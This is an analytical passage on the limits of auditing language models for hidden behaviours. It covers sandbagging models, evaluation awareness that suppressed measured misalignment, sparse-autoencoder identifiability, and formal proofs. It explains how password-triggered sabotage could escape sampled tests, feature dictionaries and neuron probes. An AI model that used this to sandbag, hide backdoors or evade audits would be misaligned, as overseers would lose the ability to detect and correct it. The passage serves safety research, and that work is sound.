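An audit that misses a planted behaviour proves that its methods can fail. Finding the behaviour is weaker evidence that the methods work, because the makers chose what to hide and may have made it unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the behaviours they planted came from narrow fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of a model's representations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* likewise finds that comparing a model with its earlier version shows such changes concentrated in few directions. A goal that develops throughout training might leave traces spread across more of them.

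Planted cases can also be harder to detect than real ones. The sandbagging models were trained directly to underperform, so they never had to reason about when to do it. A real model might have to reason about this in writing, where a monitor could read it. However, the sandbagging models' makers were not allowed to train them against tools that read internals, so the probes' partial success applies only to tools that developers keep out of training.

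Auditors in these games also know that there is probably something to find. In AuditBench, every model has a hidden behaviour and the agent gets ten guesses, so its success rates don't measure how often it would wrongly accuse a model without one. The sandbagging game included benign models, but two of its five were sandbagging, which may be a far higher share than in reality. Suppose a test catches 90% of sandbagging models and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones. About 86% of its alarms would be correct if two in five models were sandbagging, but only about 8% if one in a hundred were.

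The number of cases is also small. Training on one demonstration fully recovered the hidden capabilities of both sandbagging models in the main game, but a method that works only half the time would succeed on both models in one game out of four. Both models started from Llama 3.3 70B, and only one team of auditors took part.

Studying behaviours that nobody planted avoids some of these problems. Kane and colleagues' result for Qwen's false claims about running code is one example. The unlearned models are another, because their developers wanted to remove the knowledge and left it behind by accident. In both cases, though, the researchers already knew which behaviour or subject to test. An auditor who finds nothing in a new model doesn't have that knowledge and can't check the answer with the model's makers afterwards.

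## What can an audit guarantee, and on what assumptions?

An auditor who finds nothing still has to state what the search rules out, and that guarantee can take three forms. If the worry is that the model sometimes slips security flaws into the code it writes, a worst-case guarantee would be that it never does this on any input in a stated set, including inputs an adversary picks from that set. A statistical guarantee, like the one the 3/n rule gives, limits how often it happens on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, with a known chance of being wrong. A conditional guarantee has the form "if the model's features are linear, sparse and present in our sample, then our list contains them all". Even if this implication is proved, the conclusion can be false when a condition fails.

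Statistical guarantees also depend on assumptions. Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases. Nanda and colleagues report that when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Running more of the same tests would have tightened the bound around zero without exposing the problem, because the model recognised the tests. The 8% isn't a reliable estimate of the rate in real use either, since subtracting a vector can have other effects.

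A statistical guarantee can also limit false alarms. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies a method for controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of mistakes among the items a test selects. If an auditor keeps this rate at 10%, on average at most one in ten of the selected features will be spurious. The method doesn't limit how many real features the test misses.

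### When activations have only one possible dictionary

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) presents a method meant to learn a dictionary in which every feature of the network has a closely matching entry. This can succeed only if the activations determine the dictionary. If two very different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well, we can't tell from the activations which one the model uses.

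*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves conditions under which activations determine the dictionary, or set of directions, that produced them. It assumes that each activation is a sum of at most k of m fixed directions, each scaled by any positive or negative strength. The main condition, called the spark condition, is that two different lists of strengths, each with at most k nonzero entries, never produce the same activation. This requires any 2k of the directions to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Given enough suitable samples, any dictionary of the same size that rebuilds every sample exactly from at most k entries must be the original, apart from the order and scaling of its entries.

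The proof is short when only one feature is active at a time. Suppose there is one activation along each of the three spokes from the first section, and a rival dictionary has three latents but can use only one per activation. Each latent produces only multiples of a single vector, and no spoke is a multiple of another, so each activation needs its own latent, which must lie along that activation's spoke. If two features can be active at once, the spark condition fails, because code and recipe, each at strength 1, together produce the same activation as French at strength −1.

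For larger k, Hillar and Sommer consider all the samples in which the same k features are active. If there are enough of these samples, at least k of them must also share the same k latents in the rival dictionary, because the number of possible sets of latents is limited. Those latents then span the same k-dimensional space as the features. A separate lemma shows that if this happens for every set of k features, the individual directions also match.

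The drawback is the number of samples. With randomly chosen strengths, k + 1 samples for every possible set of k features are enough. If 50 of a million features are active at a time, there are about 10²³⁵ such sets, which means roughly 10²³⁷ activations. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion. Hillar and Sommer prove only that this many samples are sufficient and say that the number could probably be reduced.

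### How language models compare with the conditions

The spark condition is probably the easiest to meet. Random directions satisfy it almost surely if the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times k·ln(m/k), where m is the number of features and k is the number active at once. For a million features with 50 active, k·ln(m/k) is about 500. The other conditions are less likely to hold.

The theorem assumes that every feature is a single direction. Circular representations of weekdays seem to violate this assumption, but that interpretation is contested. Shi and colleagues note that a circle can also arise when a layer compresses several correlated one-dimensional features. They also point out that a sparse autoencoder still returns a reconstruction when its assumptions are false. An auditor therefore can't treat the autoencoder's successful training as evidence that the model's features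 have the assumed form.

Exact reconstruction is another condition that real dictionaries don't meet, since even the better ones described earlier left about 15% of the variance unexplained. If some error is allowed, many dictionaries may meet the condition. Nobody knows the right dictionary size either. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts recovery as complete even if the dictionary contains extra entries that are never active, but in practice extra latents split features or learn combinations instead of staying inactive. Shi and colleagues describe a wider dictionary as a source of candidate directions, which still need evidence that the model uses them.

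*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* also assumes that features are active independently of one another and equally often. Neither is true of real text. In artificial tests by Korznikov and colleagues, unequal frequencies alone made the best autoencoder miss more than half the features.

The condition that matters most for hidden capabilities is that the feature appears in the samples. No algorithm, whatever its theoretical guarantees, can recover a feature that was never active in the sampled activations.

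### Getting the same dictionary twice

An auditor can't compare a dictionary with the model's true features, but can train a second dictionary and check whether the two agree. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if any two training runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and latent strengths, ignoring the order and sign of the latents.

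Two training runs can learn the same dictionary and still assign different strengths to its latents. Suppose the dictionary has perpendicular latents for "French" and "recipe", plus a "French recipe" latent on the diagonal between them. The activation for a French recipe can be described exactly as 1 unit of "French" plus 1 unit of "recipe", or as √2 units of "French recipe". A monitor on the "French" latent would detect the text in a run that used the first description and miss it in a run that used the second.

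A condition from compressed sensing, the restricted isometry property, excludes such cases. If z is a list of strengths and D is the dictionary, it requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some δ below 1, so the activation's squared length has to stay close to the sum of the squared strengths. If two different lists gave the same activation, their difference would give an activation of zero, which the inequality forbids. In the example, the difference is 1, 1 and −√2. Its squares add up to 4, but the activation is zero.

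Checking this for every combination of latents would take far too long. Nelson and colleagues check only combinations formed by merging two sets of latents that were active in the data. They prove that this is enough to make the strengths nearly unique, provided the data also contains varied combinations of latents. They also change the standard design, for example by allowing negative strengths, so that opposite directions no longer need separate latents. Their versions were more stable than ordinary TopK autoencoders and had lower reconstruction error.

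Checking only combinations that occur in the data makes the condition measurable but limits the guarantee to that data. Nelson and colleagues treat agreement between runs as necessary for finding the model's true features. An auditor can't treat it as sufficient, because two runs can agree perfectly and both miss a feature that was never active in the training text.

### Proofs about a network's behaviour

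Formal verification treats the network as a mathematical function and proves that every input in a set leads to an allowed output, so it doesn't depend on identifying the network's features. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete for networks built with the ReLU, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Later tools have handled image networks with millions of parameters, typically proving that small changes to one picture's pixels can't change its label.

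A hidden trigger in a language model may look nothing like a small change to a known input. The auditor would also need a mathematical definition of the forbidden output, which is easy to write for "the aircraft is told to turn left" but hard for "the program contains a deliberate security flaw."

In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues used interpretability to shorten proofs about small transformers. One task was to output the largest of four numbers, each with 64 possible values. That gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and running the model on all of them proves its accuracy. A compact proof instead uses an explanation of how the model works. For example, if the model's attention goes mostly to the largest number and a later step copies that number to the output, the proof can bound how much the rest of the model disturbs this mechanism without trying each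 input. The researchers compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds on accuracy.

The main obstacle was that small errors the explanation didn't cover could add up. Suppose it leaves out 100 terms, each between −0.1 and 0.1. If their signs are random, they typically add up to less than 1, but a worst-case proof has to allow for a total of 10. Assuming the terms mostly cancel would give a more useful number, but the result would no longer be a proof. ARC accepts this tradeoff in its estimates from the weights.

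Wilson Wu and colleagues later extended compact proofs to networks with one hidden layer that had learned the multiplication table of a 120-element group. They proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. The table has only 14,400 entries, whereas a language model has about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token inputs.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want to control the leftover errors with renormalisation, a set of methods from physics, in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. To describe a magnet, a physicist averages over small groups of atoms, then over groups of groups, and tracks how each detail affects the result. Details whose influence shrinks at every step can be left out, while those whose influence grows are called relevant, even if they began very small. Greenspan and colleagues propose a similar procedure for networks, with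 a bound on how much the discarded details could change the result.

This definition of relevance could suit auditing better than variance does, because a method that followed influence through later layers should keep a small but decisive switch like the one in the earlier example. But the paper is a research agenda and doesn't give such a guarantee for any language model. It leaves open what should serve as distance in a network, and it aims for guarantees "or at least diagnostics".

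### Lewis Smith's criticism of listing every feature

In 2024 Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, questioned whether a complete list of features would establish safety. Smith accepts that models represent many things as directions. But the proposal to list every feature depends on the much stronger claim that models represent everything this way. It also assumes that people can understand the meaning of each direction in isolation.

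Smith doubts that the world divides neatly into simple concepts. A model might treat "dog" as one concept, or as a combination of many breeds. Six directions are enough to represent colored shapes with three colors and three shapes, but a large dictionary may learn nine latents, one for each combination. The extra latents would not make the dictionary more accurate. Some directions may also have no meaning outside the computation, like a counter that tracks how many times a program has repeated a step.

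A system can also act on something it doesn't represent anywhere. When the chess program AlphaZero prefers one move to another after a long search, the reason may lie in the whole search, with no internal variable that records it. Bacteria behave as if they were trying to spread their genes, but they don't represent that goal. Similarly, a model could deceive people through many separate habits without having a "deception" feature for an auditor to find. Smith applies the same argument to estimates of how many features are missing. A model may be able to name a San Francisco coffee shop without having a direction for it, so Olah's inference that there are a billion features isn't secure.

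The argument from habits is weaker for plans that a model must adapt to new situations. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. Experiments with the Jacobian lens show that several kinds of flexible reasoning pass through readable directions, but a guarantee would require showing that all flexible reasoning does, which nobody has done.

Even a complete and perfectly accurate list would leave the interference between connections that Turner and colleagues describe.

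Despite these objections, Smith considers the search for explicit representations perfectly useful for finding examples of worrying behaviour, since one example doesn't depend on the rest of the list. An auditor can also make limited negative claims, such as "removing these 200 latents doesn't change how the model answers these questions". But the auditor can't conclude that the model is safe because none of the listed features is dangerous.

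### What researchers expect from interpretability

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly set the company a target for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 (Gülen, 2025, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*). In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he compared the long-term aim to a medical scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, and bet strongly that this would exist within 5 to 10 years. Even the ambitious 2027 target was statistical, because detecting most problems would still miss some.

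Nanda argued in a 2025 essay that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests will make safeguards for superintelligent systems highly reliable, which Nanda tentatively defined as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. The claim excludes breakthroughs by large numbers of AI researchers, whose effect Nanda felt unable to predict. Nanda had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to such reliability, but came to think that this view held behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. The essay still recommends interpretability as one of several layers of protection.

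In an interview with Wiblin recorded that July, Nanda said that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be a real help alongside other methods. If those rates apply evenly, an auditor would miss about 19% of the times the model uses a concept. *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as seeing no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want.

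On December 1, 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it was turning away from full decomposition. Nanda and colleagues explained that they had spent much of 2024 making SAEs rebuild activations more accurately, without knowing how much accuracy a useful tool would need. They had also predicted that classifiers built from SAE latents would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They still found SAEs useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, and didn't rule out more ambitious goals succeeding with more time. One reader objected that important discoveries rarely come from working backwards from a practical goal.

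Lindsey reported in Anthropic's update of December 3, 2026 that tools for translating activations into text were becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. That falls short of Amodei's target, with 2027 less than a month away.

### A sample audit statement

A useful audit statement lists the inputs, directions and components the auditors examined, and what each result supports. In the example below, a team looks for a model that deliberately puts flaws into code. All the figures are invented.

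| What the team examined (invented figures) | Result | Sentence the figures support |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs:** 3 million coding requests, sampled at random from real use, with a detector that caught 80% of flaws in a trial | No flaws flagged | "With 95% confidence, the model inserts a flaw in fewer than 1.25 of every million such requests, if the detector works as well here as in the trial." |
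| **Directions:** descriptions of 200,000 latents, chosen at random from a dictionary of 1 million | None mentions sabotage | "With 95% confidence, fewer than 14 descriptions in this dictionary mention sabotage." |
| **Components:** all 400,000 neurons, each pushed up and down on ten coding prompts | No flaws found | "We found no flaw on these ten prompts when we pushed any single neuron at this strength." |

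The figure for inputs comes from the 3/n rule, with n equal to 80% of 3 million. For directions, each latent had an 80% chance of being left out of the random selection. If 14 descriptions mentioned sabotage, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. But a single such latent may be enough to matter, and if there were only one, the team would have had an 80% chance of missing it.

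The team examined 100% of the neurons, 20% of the dictionary and a negligible share of all possible requests. Averaging these percentages would be meaningless, and none of the results supports the claim that the model does not sabotage code. Suppose a password makes the model insert flaws, but only when two neurons are active together. If the password appeared in neither the 3 million requests nor the training text, the requests would not trigger the flaws and the dictionary would have no latent for the password. Pushing one neuron at a time would also have no effect, so all three sentences in the table would still be true.

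### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

It is tempting to combine the methods by multiplying their miss rates. If one method misses 20% of hidden behaviours and another misses 30%, multiplying gives 6%. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The second factor equals 30% only if the failures are independent. Both methods fail in 20% of cases if the second misses everything the first misses, and in none if each catches whatever the other misses.

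Audit methods often miss the same hidden behaviours because they share inputs. Suppose that 90% of hidden behaviours leave some trace on ordinary text, and that each of three methods independently misses 10% of these. The other 10% appear only when the input contains a password, and all three methods miss them. Each method then misses 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 19% of hidden behaviours. If the methods' overall failures were independent, all three would miss the same behaviour 0.19³, or about 0.7%, of the time. In this example, they do so 0.9 × 0.1³ + 0.1, or about 10%, of the time.

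Adding a fourth method of the same kind would barely lower the combined miss rate, because nearly all the remaining misses involve passwords. A method that misses half of all hidden behaviours, whether or not they need a password, would lower it to about 5%. Comparing the weights with an earlier version, or training the model on demonstrations of the behaviour, might be such a method, since neither requires the auditor to know the password. Auditors should therefore choose the next method for how little its misses overlap with those of the first three, even if its own miss rate is high.

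Real audits rarely have the numbers for this calculation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. Miss rates measured on planted behaviours may not apply to other behaviours, and they can change with each new model. For example, OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.
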